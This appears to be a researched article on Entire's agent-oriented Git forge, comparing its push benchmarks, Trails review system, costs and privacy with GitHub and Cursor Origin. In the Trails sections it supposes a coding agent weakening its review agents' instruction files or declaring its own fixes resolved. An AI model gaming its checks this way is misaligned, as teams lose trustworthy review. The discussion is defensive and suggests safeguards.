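By the autumn, GitHub was recording 3.35 billion pushes a month, or about 1,300 a second on average, so the chart's figure of 4.7 a second can't be the capacity of the whole service. It must be the rate GitHub accepts from one tester, probably on one repository, as in July. That limit still matters to a team running many agents on one codebase.

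The chart gives one number for each service and omits the number of agents, the size of the repository and the kind of branch. It also doesn't show whether GitHub's servers had reached their maximum speed or GitHub was deliberately limiting the tester. If the chart used 128 agents, as the July test did, 4.7 pushes a second would mean an average wait of 27 seconds for each push, which looks more like a queue or a rate limit than slow storage. Hosts limit individual customers to protect everyone else, but Entire could test its own servers without such a limit.

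This kind of limit can also be a mistake. In its 2021 account, GitHub described finding a setting that made some pushes wait even though the servers had room for them. When GitHub removed the setting, many push errors on very large repositories immediately disappeared.

Entire's own result fell 29% between the two sets of figures, from 586 pushes a second to 418, and the chart doesn't explain why. Entire's July claim of an "up to 25x" advantage over competitors suggests that the tests were different. If that claim rests on the 586 figure, the slowest rival must have managed at least 23 pushes a second, but three of the four rivals in the later chart are below that. Either Entire left those three out in July, or it changed the test conditions in a way that lowered everybody's results. More distant agents, a larger repository or a busier network could each have lowered them, so the two numbers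 don't show whether Entire's servers became slower.

Nobody outside the company appears to have published a rerun of either test. Anyone with accounts on the five services could attempt one, since ForgeMark is public and Entire spent part of July making it easier to run on other hosts. The most informative rerun would vary the number of agents and the size of the repository, and include a run in which all the agents push to one branch. It should also be recent, because GitHub's figure of 4.7 may soon be out of date. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes how GitHub is replacing its storage so that thousands of agents can push to one repository at once.

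The website also calls Entire "the fastest Git network on Earth", a claim that at least two developers of Git servers could dispute. Rickard, in *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*, reports 4.79 million pushes an hour to a single repository on a server he is building, or about 1,330 a second, more than twice Entire's July result. He also reports 27.8 million clones an hour, nearly 49 times Entire's figure. The comparison is loose because these are his own measurements, the pushes went to 1,408 branches rather than 128, and the repository he cloned contained only a starter template for websites. Enroute's *Fast, programmable git infrastructure on object storage* advertises "thousands of pushes per second". Entire's evidence shows at most that it is faster than the four services in its chart.

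### Who needs 418 pushes a second?

The online shop doesn't need Entire's speed. Its ten agents make twenty pushes in total, which GitHub could accept in just over four seconds, even at the rate Entire's chart gives for it, and Entire could accept in a twentieth of a second. Nobody would notice the difference, because each agent spends minutes reading code and running tests.

If each agent pushes once a minute, it takes about 280 agents working on the same repository to reach GitHub's 4.7 pushes a second, and about 25,000 to reach Entire's 418. Few companies run even 280. The AI laboratory that wrote its own replacement for Git was merging more than 30,000 changes a day by September. At ten pushes for each merge, it would average 3.5 pushes a second over the day and probably go well past GitHub's figure at busy times. A customer like that would run into GitHub's limit but need far less capacity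 than Entire offers.

Some developers expect such fleets to become common. Rickard thinks the best software teams will throw away far more code than they merge, because their agents will try many versions of each change and keep one. Entire-only branches suit this approach because the rejected versions never need to reach GitHub. For most teams today, though, faster cloning is the more useful half of the product, and they can get it through a mirror without moving their code.

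Pushing code is also only one step in getting a change to customers. If a ten-minute CI run follows every push, cutting the push from several seconds to a fifth of a second barely shortens the developer's wait. ForgeMark doesn't time tests, reviews or merges. It doesn't measure how often a service breaks down either, and a two-minute test can't show whether Entire will meet its target of 99.99% uptime.

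### Is the network decentralised?

Entire uses "distributed" and "decentralized" almost interchangeably, but a distributed system runs on machines in many places, while a decentralised one has no single organisation in charge of those machines.

GitHub has been distributed for years. GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017) explained how the company could keep copies of a repository in distant data centres, so that some would survive a regional disaster and users could read from the nearest copy. GitHub is still not decentralised, because one company runs all of it.

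Radicle, an open-source forge, is a better example of decentralisation. Its users' computers pass copies of repositories directly to one another, and no single entity controls the network. If Radicle's developers abandoned the project, its users could keep exchanging code with the software they already had.

Entire is much closer to GitHub than to Radicle. The company runs the control plane, decides which accounts may join and chooses where to open regions. If it closed, a team with mirrors would still have its originals on GitHub, and a team with native repositories could recover the code from its clones. Both would then need another service, because no one else runs a part of Entire's network that could take over.

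The network also seems to rely on Amazon. The mirror addresses in Dohmke's July instructions include `aws-us-east-2` and `aws-eu-central-1`, which refer to Amazon's data centre regions in Ohio and Frankfurt. A European bank that is uneasy about American hosts would have its code stored in Germany, but on machines that appear to belong to an American company.

Regional storage can depend on a shared login system, and a copy of a repository in Sydney is of little use to a developer if that system refuses their login. Entire had been rejecting some signed-in requests from Australian and Indian users because it didn't recognise their regions' access tokens, which prove who is making a request. Entire (2026) announced the fix on 24 August.

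In July, Entire was fairly open that its network was not yet decentralised. Dohmke wrote that the company would "decentralize and open source our Git network" in the coming months. By October, its website already described "a decentralized network built for thousands of agents cloning and pushing at once". Entire had added native hosting and another region in between, but neither gave anyone outside the company control over any part of the network.

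### The promised open-source server

That would change if Entire kept two of its July promises, to publish the software behind its Git servers and to let customers run their own. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at the time that the company planned to release the server software and the benchmark suite.

Entire published the benchmark straight away. It has since published other useful software, including git-sync, which copies branches from one host to another, and go-nuts, a toolkit for passing messages between programs, which Entire (2026) released in July. These could help a developer build a hosting service, but they aren't enough on their own.

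Entire doesn't appear to have released the server itself. In early September, its GitHub page listed six main projects, including ForgeMark and git-sync, but no Git server. The company had 30 public repositories in all, so it could have released the server without listing it among the main projects, though it would be odd to leave out its central product. Self-hosting doesn't seem to be available yet either.

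Dohmke's July plans also included branch histories that reveal tampering and that any user's software can check without trusting the host. An open, decentralised network would need something like this because strangers might run the servers that hold a branch. At present, customers have to trust only Entire to report correctly where a branch points.

Publishing the server's code would let outsiders inspect how it confirms a push and test it on equal hardware, which would settle several of the doubts about the speed figures. But the network might still depend on Entire. Dohmke's plan mentions "self-hosted nodes" without explaining who would run the control plane for them. If the nodes relied on Entire to authorize logins, a bank that kept all its code on its own machines could still be unable to let its agents in during an outage at Entire.

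## What did Entire launch in October 2026, and how does it replace the pull request?

On 26 October 2026 Entire opened sign-ups for its forge to anyone, though still as a preview. Teams can now review, test and merge changes there as well as host code. *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Entire told reporters it had built the platform on "fundamentally new primitives", or basic building blocks. Much of it is familiar, though, including repositories, branches, approvals and automated checks. The main new feature is the Trail, which replaces the pull request.

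Entire launched with connections to two CI companies, Depot and Buildkite, for running automated tests. Both offer commands meant to carry over a team's existing GitHub Actions workflows, so the team may not have to rewrite them before trying Entire.

Entire had been developing trails for months. Entire's *trail* (2026), a code documentation page from April, describes them as records attached to a branch that cover the "why/what", meaning what a person wanted, while checkpoints cover the "how/when". In May, Entire (2026) added a command that has several agents review a branch. The October platform combines trails with agent review and can also block a merge.

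Saying that Trails replace pull requests is a slight overstatement. In Entire's glossary, a Trail covers "one branch and one pull request". If a team mirrors its repository from GitHub, the Trail sits on top of an ordinary GitHub pull request.

### How a Trail works

A change goes through these steps:

1. **Goal.** A developer writes down what the change should achieve, or an agent pushes a branch and the Trail starts from that. The goal stays with the work until the merge.
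2. **Push.** Each push starts several review agents, which Entire calls runners. Every runner works in a sandbox, an isolated machine in the cloud.
3. **Scores.** The agents examine the code separately, and each gives a score with its reasons. The default set includes risk, confidence, drift (how far the code departs from the goal), security and general review. Many of Entire's own repositories use "Security", "Slop" and "Human Review Required", Cornelißen reports. "Slop" is slang for careless AI output.
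4. **Findings.** An agent reports each problem separately, such as a bug or a missing test. A finding can include a severity, the agent's confidence, the file and line, and a suggested correction, as a proposed change to Entire's command-line tool shows.
5. **Recent runs.** The page displays the latest scores beside those from the previous five runs, so a reviewer can see whether they are settling down.
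6. **Gates.** The team chooses the conditions for merging in each repository. It can require passing CI, human approvals and no open findings. Somebody has to resolve each finding or dismiss it with a reason.
7. **Merge.** Once the change meets every condition, the page marks it as ready.

A Trail can also span several repositories. If the online shop keeps its website and phone app in separate repositories, a change to the login needs two pull requests on GitHub, and somebody has to remember to merge both. A single Trail can show them together. On its homepage, Entire promises a view across repositories, but not that both changes will merge at the same moment. If one merge succeeded and the other failed, the app could still stop working with the website.

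Teams can write their own review agents. Entire says an experimental setup command also adapts the default agents to a repository, using its documentation, merged pull requests, past findings and the code that changes most often. For the shop, that might produce a risk agent that checks payment code especially closely.

The agents' instructions are files in the repository, which makes them easy to review but also easy to change. A coding agent could weaken a reviewer's instructions in the same branch as the code under review. Whether that would work depends on whether Entire uses the instructions on the new branch or those on the main branch. A cautious team would require a person to approve any edit to the instructions. Entire's command-line tool guards against a similar danger. The company's security documentation describes how a pull request could include a settings file that made every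 developer's machine run a harmful program, so the tool ignores that setting if it comes from the repository.

### A change that passes its tests and leaks invoices

Suppose the shop wants to let customers download their invoices. The developer enters that as the goal, and a coding agent builds a page for each invoice, with an address ending in the invoice number, such as `/invoices/1042`.

The code checks that the visitor has signed in, then finds invoice 1042 and sends it without checking whose it is. Anyone with an account can therefore change the number in the web address and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. The sample high-severity finding on Entire's homepage is a similar fault, in which an export feature skips the access check and lets any signed-in user read other teams' discussions.

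The agent also writes two tests. In one, a customer downloads her own invoice, and in the other, the page blocks a visitor who hasn't signed in. Both pass, because neither involves a second customer.

With invented scores, the Trail might look like this after the first push and after the repair:

| | First push | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 64% | 8% |
| Drift from the goal | 3% | 3% |
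| Test coverage | 84% | 85% |
| CI | Passed | Passed |
| Open findings | 1, high severity | None |
| Human approval | Missing | Given |
| Merge | Blocked | Allowed |

The drift and test coverage scores don't help here. Drift is low because the agent built what the developer asked for, and the goal didn't mention other people's invoices. Test coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so it can't reveal a check that was never written.

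The security agent catches the fault by comparing the new page with the rest of the shop, where every other page checks the owner. It flags the line that sends the invoice. The coding agent then adds the check, writes a test with two customers and pushes again, and the review agents run again.

Entire's tool has a command that resolves a finding and attaches a note, such as the identifier of the commit that fixed it. If the coding agent may run this command, it can declare its own fix successful. The team could forbid this, or allow it and have the human approver check the notes.

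The approver also has to decide who should be able to see an invoice, and can't decide that from a score. Some of the shop's customers are companies, where one employee places the order and an accountant needs the invoice. The repaired code shows an invoice only to the person who placed the order, so the accountant can't see it. That is safe and matches the goal as written, but it may not be what the shop wants. An agent could raise the question, but someone who knows the customers has to answer it.

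If the security agent had missed the fault, the page would have shown low risk, passing tests and no findings, just as it would for a safe change. An approver who trusted the page would have had little reason to open the code. If no approval had been required, the change could have merged straight away.

The scores may not block anything. Cornelißen's examples of gates are findings, CI and approvals, and the sample on Entire's homepage adds only deployment. A team that wants a high "Human Review Required" score to bring in a person should check that such a score stops the merge.

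### Is it safe to merge without reading every line?

Many teams already merge code that nobody has reviewed, so the promise Bishop reported, that developers can merge without reading every line, is less radical than it sounds. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a Faros AI analysis of 22,000 developers that compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and the median time in review grew more than fivefold. Imperfect review agents could be better than no review, even if they did worse than a careful colleague.

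Reading every line is also a poor way to check some changes. One branch on Entire's homepage adds 832 lines and deletes 41,678. At one second a line, reading them all would take almost 12 hours, and the deleted lines wouldn't show whether another part of the program still needs them. A reviewer could find that out much faster by searching the code and running a good set of tests.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* gives another reason to think automated review could work. It breaks down CodeRabbit's December 2025 comparison of AI-assisted and human pull requests by type of problem. Logic and correctness errors were about 75% more common in the AI-assisted ones, security problems were 1.5 to 2 times as common, and readability problems were more than three times as common. If the weaknesses are that predictable, a team can build reviewers to look for them.

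Such a reviewer is well suited to catching a missing ownership check, because the rest of the shop's code has examples of the correct one. Other faults are harder to see. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' changes contained more duplicated code and technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. The code often looks clean and passes its tests, so people approve it easily. An agent that reviews one change at a time could approve each of ten near-identical functions, because none is wrong on its own.

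Entire's glossary tells teams to review the Trail "instead of the raw diff", the display of added and deleted lines. CodeRabbit's *AI can write more code than teams can review* argues instead that a reviewer should start from an organised explanation of the change and then test it against the code. "The goal is not to read less code," the company writes. CodeRabbit has a commercial reason to defend pull requests, because it sells a review tool that works with them. But its advice suits the invoice example. The approver needs to read the perhaps five lines that decide who gets the invoice, and a summary that hid them would do harm.

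To judge the promise, a team would need to know how many serious faults the agents catch and how often they raise false alarms. Entire doesn't appear to have published either figure for Trails. CodeRabbit's study counts the problems its own product reported, but doesn't establish how many were real or how many the product missed. Treude and Baltes collected measurements from across the industry and found none that tested whether any of the proposed new mechanisms improves review. Twenty-two of their documents make Dohmke's complaint that the reasons behind agents' code get lost, but none reports a test of whether stored sessions help reviewers find defects.

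The researchers plan an experiment in which developers will review agents' changes in one of four conditions: with the code alone, with the prompt, with a short summary of the reasons, or with the full session. They will measure how many defects the developers find, how many false alarms they raise, whether their decisions to accept are correct, and how long they take. This would test Entire's checkpoints fairly well, but testing Trails would require a fifth condition in which reviewers also see agents' scores and findings, because a reassuring score might make people less careful.

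### Several agents and one blind spot

Several reviewers should catch more faults than one, but how many more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose agents review 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain a serious security fault. One agent catches 80 of the 100 faulty changes and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones.

If three such agents made their mistakes independently, all three would miss a given fault only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so on average fewer than one of the 100 faults would get through. But about 244 sound changes would draw at least one false alarm, and somebody would have to look into each one.

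Now suppose all three agents are unable to detect the same 10 of the 100 faults, perhaps because those faults involve an unwritten company rule. Each agent still catches 80 faults when tested alone, but together the three miss about 10 instead of fewer than one. Adding a fourth or fifth agent would hardly help.

Entire's agents run separately, but they can still make the same mistakes, particularly if they use the same model. A model that learned from thousands of examples with a weak access check may write that check and then accept it when it reviews the code. It may also rate code that resembles its own too favorably. The default agents also do different jobs. In the invoice example, an agent that scores drift isn't looking for a missing ownership check, so the shop may have only one or two agents that could catch it.

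An error in the session record can mislead several reviewers at once. Entire's *review* instructions, which developers can install in their own agents, have the agent read the session transcripts to learn the intent before it examines the code. If the coding agent wrongly wrote in its session that "another service checks who owns the invoice", every reviewer that reads the session first starts with the same false belief. Having one agent read the code without the session would be an easy precaution.

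Using models from different companies should help too. The review agents run on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Entire's *Review and recap agent work* shows developers how to compare the two on one branch. The models may still have learned from much of the same public code, so their mistakes won't be fully independent.

In their own research, Treude and Baltes similarly had a Claude model and a GPT model classify the documents separately, and the two agreed on 88% of 819 decisions. The models agreed almost perfectly on what kind of mechanism a document proposed, scoring 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They scored only 0.46 on whether a document belonged in the review, which is more a matter of judgment. The researchers warn that both models could make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't prove them right.

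One of the researchers therefore read the source documents wherever the two models disagreed. He also checked a random 15% of the 550 decisions where both models agreed with an earlier AI-assisted classification, and changed one. Classifying documents is easier than finding security faults, so that low error rate is weak evidence of how well models would check code. The method would still suit Trails well. A team could read the changes its agents disagree on, plus a random sample of those that every agent passed.

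The sample would slowly give the team its own estimate of what the agents miss. Reading 25 changes a month at 15 minutes each takes a little over six hours. If 2% of the passed changes contained a serious fault, the team would find one every two months on average, provided its readers recognised it.

Other toolmakers have been more cautious about giving AI a vote. Gerrit, an older open-source review tool, now lets teams label comments and votes as AI-generated and shows an icon next to them. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Gerrit's permission for AI review is off unless an administrator grants it.

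### How many teams have replaced pull requests?

Very few have reported doing so. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents that 31 organisations and individuals published between October 2025 and 6 October 2026. They included company announcements, project policies, essays and press articles. In 44 of them, the writers took a position:

| Position | Documents |
|---|---|
| Restrict who may open pull requests | 12 |
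| Replace pull requests with something else | 11 |
| Keep them and add tools | 9 |
| Keep them and attach a new kind of record | 9 |
| Keep them but leave GitHub | 2 |
| Drop both pull requests and human review | 1 |

Of the 11 documents that favoured replacing the pull request, five came from or covered Zed, a code editor company. Five others were essays by programmers, and the last was a project maintainer's proposal. Only Zed reported using its replacement, a tool called Delta, and only to develop Delta itself. By 16 September, 33 people had made 570 changes in Delta. Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor.

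These numbers describe the documents the researchers found, so they don't measure how common each practice is among software teams. Vendors wrote 22 of the 50 documents, and the search began from one article about Zed, which may have given the company extra weight.

The search also ended 20 days before Entire opened its platform, so the review covers Entire's checkpoints but not the launch of Trails. Entire uses Trails in many of its own repositories, so it is another company that has tried its own replacement for the pull request. That experience is useful, but a company's engineers have more reason than outside customers to put up with its product's faults.

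Treude and Baltes divide the work of a pull request into five roles, which make a good test for Trails. Trails clearly cover integration, meaning that changes can be tested and merged together. They also cover review, though it remains to be seen how well the agents do it. They address rationale, because the goal and linked sessions record the reasons for a change, and accountability, because the approvals gate records who accepted it.

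The pull request's remaining role, external contribution, is the difficult one to replace. On GitHub, a stranger can copy a public project, fix a bug and offer the fix in a pull request. Neither Entire's glossary nor Cornelißen's account explains how someone without write access would start a Trail. If the project is mirrored from GitHub, a stranger can still open a pull request there. If it is hosted only on Entire, it is also unclear who would pay for reviews of strangers' changes.

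Open-source projects have mostly responded to the large number of agents' contributions by letting fewer people contribute. Seven of the 12 documents in favour of restriction were policies that projects had already adopted. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, and the web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers. All nine documents from maintainers were about expectations for contributors, and none contained complaints about the volume of code or the strain on servers. Trails could help a maintainer sort a queue of strangers' changes, but many maintainers object to receiving those changes at all.

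### Free hosting, paid reviews

Hosting, Trails and the preconfigured runners are free during the preview, but customers prepay for the tokens that the review agents' models use. Each account gets a one-time $100 credit, which requires no credit card and expires after 90 days. Entire has not said whether hosting will stay free after the preview.

The bill depends mainly on how many agents run on each push and how often the team pushes. If one agent's review costs 20 cents, five agents cost $1 a push, and the starting credit covers 100 pushes. A large change could cost far more to review.

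The invoice change needed two pushes, so its reviews would cost $2. The shop's ten login fixes would take 20 pushes, or $20. If the team also updated every waiting branch after each merge, the total would rise to 65 pushes, or $65, and most of that would be spent on code the agents had already reviewed. The reviews may still be worth the money. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the invoice change's reviews pay for themselves once they save a little over a minute of reading or prevent one leak.

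Entire also promotes how fast it accepts pushes, but paying for a review on every push would make that speed expensive to use. At the advertised 418 pushes a second, five such review agents would cost $418 a second. A team whose coding agents save their work constantly would have to keep those branches out of Trails until the work was nearly finished, or run only a cheap reviewer on the early pushes.

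When the credit runs out, the review agents stop and everything else keeps working. The team should find out what its gates do then. A change that no agent has reviewed has no open findings, so it could pass a gate that requires "no open findings" unless Entire also requires a completed review.

### Who else sees the code?

The review agents run in cloud sandboxes hosted by two outside companies, Daytona and E2B, so the code they review has to be sent there. Claude Code and Codex send what they read to a language model, so Anthropic or OpenAI would normally receive parts of the code as well. If an agent also reads the stored sessions, they would normally receive the developers' prompts too.

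A team that uses all of this may be sharing its code with Entire, Entire's hosting provider, a sandbox provider, a model provider and a CI company. Many businesses already send code to several suppliers like these, but a bank has to list them, check their contracts and sometimes ask its own customers for permission.

A company can store its repository in Frankfurt or, since 28 October, in Britain, but Entire's review agents may process the code elsewhere. In its privacy policy, Entire promises to process data from the European Economic Area within the area where possible, and provides for standard contractual clauses, the EU's approved terms for sending personal data abroad. The policy also lists outside services for analytics and monitoring, including PostHog and Datadog.

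The contract is with Entire Inc, a Delaware company. Businesses in the EU need a data processing agreement before a supplier handles personal data for them. Cornelißen found no standard one linked from the privacy policy, so they have to ask Entire's legal department. He suggests trying Trails on a non-critical repository first, and finding out exactly what the sandbox companies receive before using it on customer-related code.

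## How do GitHub and other companies compete with Entire?

GitHub is rebuilding the storage beneath its existing service to handle agent traffic, so its customers would get the extra capacity without switching services. The work began before Entire launched anything. GitHub placed the first copy of a repository in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in August 2025, the month Dohmke resigned. Cursor and several smaller companies, like Entire, are instead offering new places to keep code.

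### One queue for each branch

Celenza (2026) set out GitHub's plan in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* on 6 October. The existing system, Spokes, locks the whole repository while its five copies agree on a push. A majority of the copies would be enough to confirm the push. But Spokes waits until every healthy copy has replied or a time limit runs out, according to ServerNews' *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure* (2026), a Russian account of a later GitHub post.

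Moving copies to Azure made the wait longer. The Azure region is about 1,600 kilometres from GitHub's own data centres, so a round trip takes around 25 milliseconds, and each push needs several.

If a push needs four, it spends a tenth of a second on the network, so a repository that accepts one push at a time can't take more than ten a second. That limit wouldn't noticeably affect the online shop, but a repository already near its limit would build up a queue.

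GitHub fixes this by locking only the branch that a push changes. If the shop's ten agents each have their own branch, all ten can push during the same tenth of a second, which raises the limit in this example to 100 pushes a second. In GitHub's internal tests, the gain was smaller, at three to four times as many writes, presumably because the pushes still share processors and disks. Two agents pushing to the main branch would still have to take turns.

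Entire's network also updates each branch separately, so both designs suit the same way of working, and neither allows simultaneous merges into one branch. This is a weakness for the many teams that merge everything into one main branch many times a day.

### What "up to 35 times" refers to

The larger figure, a 35-fold increase in write throughput, comes from GitHub's internal benchmarks of the full redesign, which Smith describes. GitHub would keep repositories in Azure Blob Storage, a form of object storage, which holds each piece of data under a name and can grow without any change to the machines that process the data. GitHub would run Git on separate machines and could add more of them when traffic rose.

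Only moving a branch's pointer would require agreement across the system. GitHub would store the new files and scan them for leaked passwords independently, and background machines would take over routine tasks such as deleting unused data.

Throughput is the number of pushes a system accepts in a given time, so a 35-fold gain doesn't mean that a single push is 35 times as fast. "Up to" means that the 35-fold gain was the best result.

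The gain could cut Entire's advertised lead over GitHub from 89 times to roughly 2.5. In Entire's ForgeMark chart, GitHub accepted 4.7 pushes a second and Entire accepted 418. A 35-fold gain would raise GitHub's rate to about 165 pushes a second. The first remedy alone, with a gain of three to four times, would raise it to between 14 and 19. The two companies ran different tests, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

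### What was already in service

White and Dye (2026) announced in *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* that by late October, GitHub had a copy of 99.99999% of its repositories in Azure. Most repositories had two of their five copies there, and Azure was handling about half of all Git traffic. When possible, GitHub sends each request to a copy in the same region, so moving copies also moves traffic.

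The rest amounts to one repository in ten million, but it includes some of the busiest on the platform, which can't absorb another 25 milliseconds on every exchange. GitHub's busiest repository received about a billion requests in August, or some 370 a second. White and Dye wrote that locking by branch "will bring over the rest", so that was still to come. GitHub's heaviest users, who have the most reason to consider Entire, were therefore waiting longest for the improvement.

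GitHub was also at an early stage in separating storage from computing. LeMagIT's *Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture* (2026) reported on 29 October that GitHub had started with its replication system and planned to do the separation next.

GitHub plans to move to object storage cautiously, by adding a temporary member to the group of copies that must agree on a push. This member writes incoming data to object storage but doesn't answer read requests, so GitHub can build a complete record there while the old copies keep serving customers. For a busy repository, the temporary member also combines changes to several branches into one write, which reduces the number of requests to the storage service.

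The separation matters more for reading than for pushing. Most GitHub repositories receive between 100 and 1,000 reads for every write, and both currently compete for the same processors and memory. Once they are separated, GitHub can add machines for CI downloads without slowing pushes.

GitHub has also gained time by adding hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that it added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage. Entire's whole $60 million would come to $15 for each of those cores. Entire has far less traffic to carry, but it can't outspend Microsoft, so its design needs to stay ahead.

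That looks difficult, because other companies are arriving at similar designs. In June, GitLab's pks-gitlab (2026) proposed in *Scaling Git* that object storage should hold the official copy of every repository, while interchangeable machines run Git on temporary local copies. GitLab had not committed to the proposal. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, has a storage product for agents that works with ordinary Git commands. In *Artifacts*, Mulroy, Carey and Silverlock justify it much as Dohmke justifies Entire, arguing that existing platforms were built for people and not for agents that run around the clock.

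### GitHub's Universe conference

GitHub held its annual conference, Universe, on 28 October, two days after Entire opened its forge. Companies plan such events months ahead, so GitHub is unlikely to have been reacting to the launch, but Entire may have picked its date with Universe in mind.

Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive whose division absorbed Dohmke's job, made the announcement. In *GitHub Universe 2026*, Parikh (2026) presented a vision of GitHub as "the most comprehensive, end-to-end software delivery system in the world". This pitch differs from Entire's because a company that already uses GitHub for planning, code, tests and security would get its agents there too, under the same contract.

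Constantin's report on the conference features the Copilot app, whose parallel sessions partly overlap with the interface Dohmke planned in February. Earlier in the year, GitHub had introduced features that partly match others in Entire, including a list of agent sessions and Copilot's ability to approve pull requests. But Copilot's review still appears in an ordinary pull request, without the row of separate scores that a Trail displays.

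GitHub is trying to make automated code review cheaper. Its engineering blog describes how it cut the cost of Copilot's reviews by giving the reviewer simpler tools for exploring code and directing it towards the evidence in the pull request. Cheaper Copilot reviews would compete more strongly with Entire's agent reviews, the only thing Entire currently sells.

### Cursor Origin

Cursor is best known for its code editor, which for years worked with repositories hosted by other companies. In June 2026 it announced its own host, Origin. Techlomedia's *Cursor Announces Origin, a GitHub Alternative Built for AI Agents* (2026) described it as a Git-compatible platform for handling changes from many agents working in parallel. Five months later, InfoQ's *Entire's Git Forge Rethinks Git Collaboration for Coding Agents* (2026) described Entire in nearly the same terms, so Entire entered a market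 where Cursor, a larger start-up, had already promoted a similar product.

Origin opened as an early beta on 17 August. Users can create repositories, push and pull with Git, search code, and open and merge pull requests, according to *Integrations*, a page of Cursor's documentation. Cursor has therefore kept the pull request, but the code, pull requests and agents now belong to one system, as *What is Cursor Origin?* explains.

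The clearest example is automations, which start a cloud agent on a schedule or whenever something happens in a repository, such as a push to the main branch. The online shop could have an agent search the whole codebase for the "greater than five" mistake each time somebody merges a change to the login code. Teams can set up the same automations for repositories on GitHub or GitLab, so automations alone are no reason to move code to Origin.

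Cursor explained its storage design in *Git at any scale*, published the day after the beta opened. Git compresses a project's files and commits into large bundles called packfiles. These work well on a laptop but are awkward on a server, because Git is designed to read them from a local disk. A host that wants several servers to share the work must therefore keep their disks in sync, which is the problem GitHub has with Spokes.

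Cursor records changes in a write-ahead log, a list of changes saved before they are carried out, and keeps the log in object storage. Ordinary Git copies on fast disks serve the users, as extracts in a thread on the forum Tildes, also called *Git at any scale*, show. If a disk is lost, the host can rebuild its contents on a new one by replaying the log. GitHub is moving toward a similar design, but it has to make the change while serving 180 million developers, whereas Cursor could start with the design.

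Origin can also copy a repository from GitHub and keep the copy synchronised. GitHub then remains the official host, as with Entire's mirrors. According to the developer site Tenten, such a copy is the safest way to try Origin. It advises teams to keep GitHub in place while they learn how permissions and automated checks work and how they would recover from a failure. This is sensible advice for any host in beta, including Entire.

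Cursor's main advantage over Entire is that many programmers already spend the day in its editor, so it can offer them hosting there without having to attract them first. Entire competes by being neutral among agents. It advertises that its platform works with any of them and displays the logos of Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Cursor. A team that uses several agents may prefer a host that doesn't sell one of them. Cursor's hosting service, Origin, accepts ordinary Git commands, so other companies' agents can push code there too, but its built-in automations run Cursor's agents.

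### Two more distant alternatives

Zed, the company behind Delta, wants to record work in much finer detail than Git does. Its DeltaDB stores each edit as it happens, including those a person or agent makes between commits. DeltaDB would be more useful than one of Entire's checkpoints for finding out when an agent retried something four times and then changed its approach. A checkpoint would better show what the developer had asked for.

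Tangled offers the decentralisation that Entire has promised but not yet delivered. It is a forge built on the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky. Anyone can run a server that holds Tangled repositories, and a developer can use one identity to contribute to projects on different servers. If one operator closed, its users would lose that server but not the whole network. However, a small operator has to keep its own server running, a job most teams pay GitHub to do.

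### GitHub, Entire and Origin compared

| | GitHub | Entire | Cursor Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official copy of the code | On GitHub | On Entire, or on GitHub if mirrored | On Origin, or on GitHub if synchronised |
| Review | Pull requests, with optional Copilot reviews | Trails, with scores from several agents | Pull requests, which Cursor's agents can review |
| Agent sessions | Session logs on GitHub, linked from the cloud agent's commits | Transcripts stored in the repository | Cursor's agents work in the same product as the code |
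| Automated checks | GitHub Actions | Depot and Buildkite | Depot |
| Who runs the servers | GitHub, or the customer with Enterprise Server | Entire, which has promised self-hosting | Cursor |
| Stage in autumn 2026 | Established service | Open preview | Early beta |

For now, price is unlikely to determine whether many teams move from GitHub to Entire. Basic hosting is free on GitHub, even for private repositories, and on Entire during the preview. A team with many agents will usually spend much more on models and automated tests than on storing code.

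Some customers may choose between GitHub and Entire based on self-hosting. A bank that must keep its code on its own machines can already buy GitHub's Enterprise Server, while Entire has only promised an equivalent. Cherry Ventures hoped Entire would attract regulated customers of this kind.

### What keeps teams on GitHub

The code itself is easy to move. The difficulty lies in everything a company has attached to the repository over the years.

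If the online shop left GitHub, it would have to recreate the rules on who may approve changes to the payment code, issue new passwords to the systems that test and release the software, and reconnect the tools that report crashes or track tasks. Old pull requests contain the arguments behind earlier decisions, and links to them are scattered through documents and chat messages. None of these jobs is hard, but the shop might forget one and not find out until a release failed.

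Microsoft's own experience suggests that moving between code hosts can take a long time. One of its engineering groups, CAP, has been moving to GitHub from Azure DevOps, an older Microsoft service for hosting code. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that some of the group's most complex repositories had not yet moved, even though Microsoft owns both services and was building a tool to transfer repositories without interrupting work on them. A customer moving to a start-up's preview would have less help.

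The group moved because its engineers wanted earlier access to Copilot's new features, a reason that also favours GitHub. Agents may cause some teams to leave GitHub by overloading it, but they also attract others.

Automated workflows used to be among the strongest ties to GitHub, but they have weakened. Depot now runs existing GitHub Actions workflows for Entire, and has done so for Cursor's Origin since the day Origin's beta opened. This helps Entire compete with GitHub but not with Cursor. Coding agents can also rewrite workflow files, but someone still has to check that the new version releases the right software.

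Outside contributors are harder to replace. A stranger who finds a bug in a public project on GitHub very likely already has an account and knows how to propose a fix. On a new forge, the same person would have to sign up and learn a new process to correct one line. Each project that stays on GitHub gives developers another reason to keep their accounts, which gives other projects a reason to stay.

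This tie matters little to a company whose code is private. It may also be weakening for public projects such as Ghostty and Ladybird, which already reject most strangers' changes and so have less to lose by leaving GitHub.

### Trying Entire without leaving GitHub

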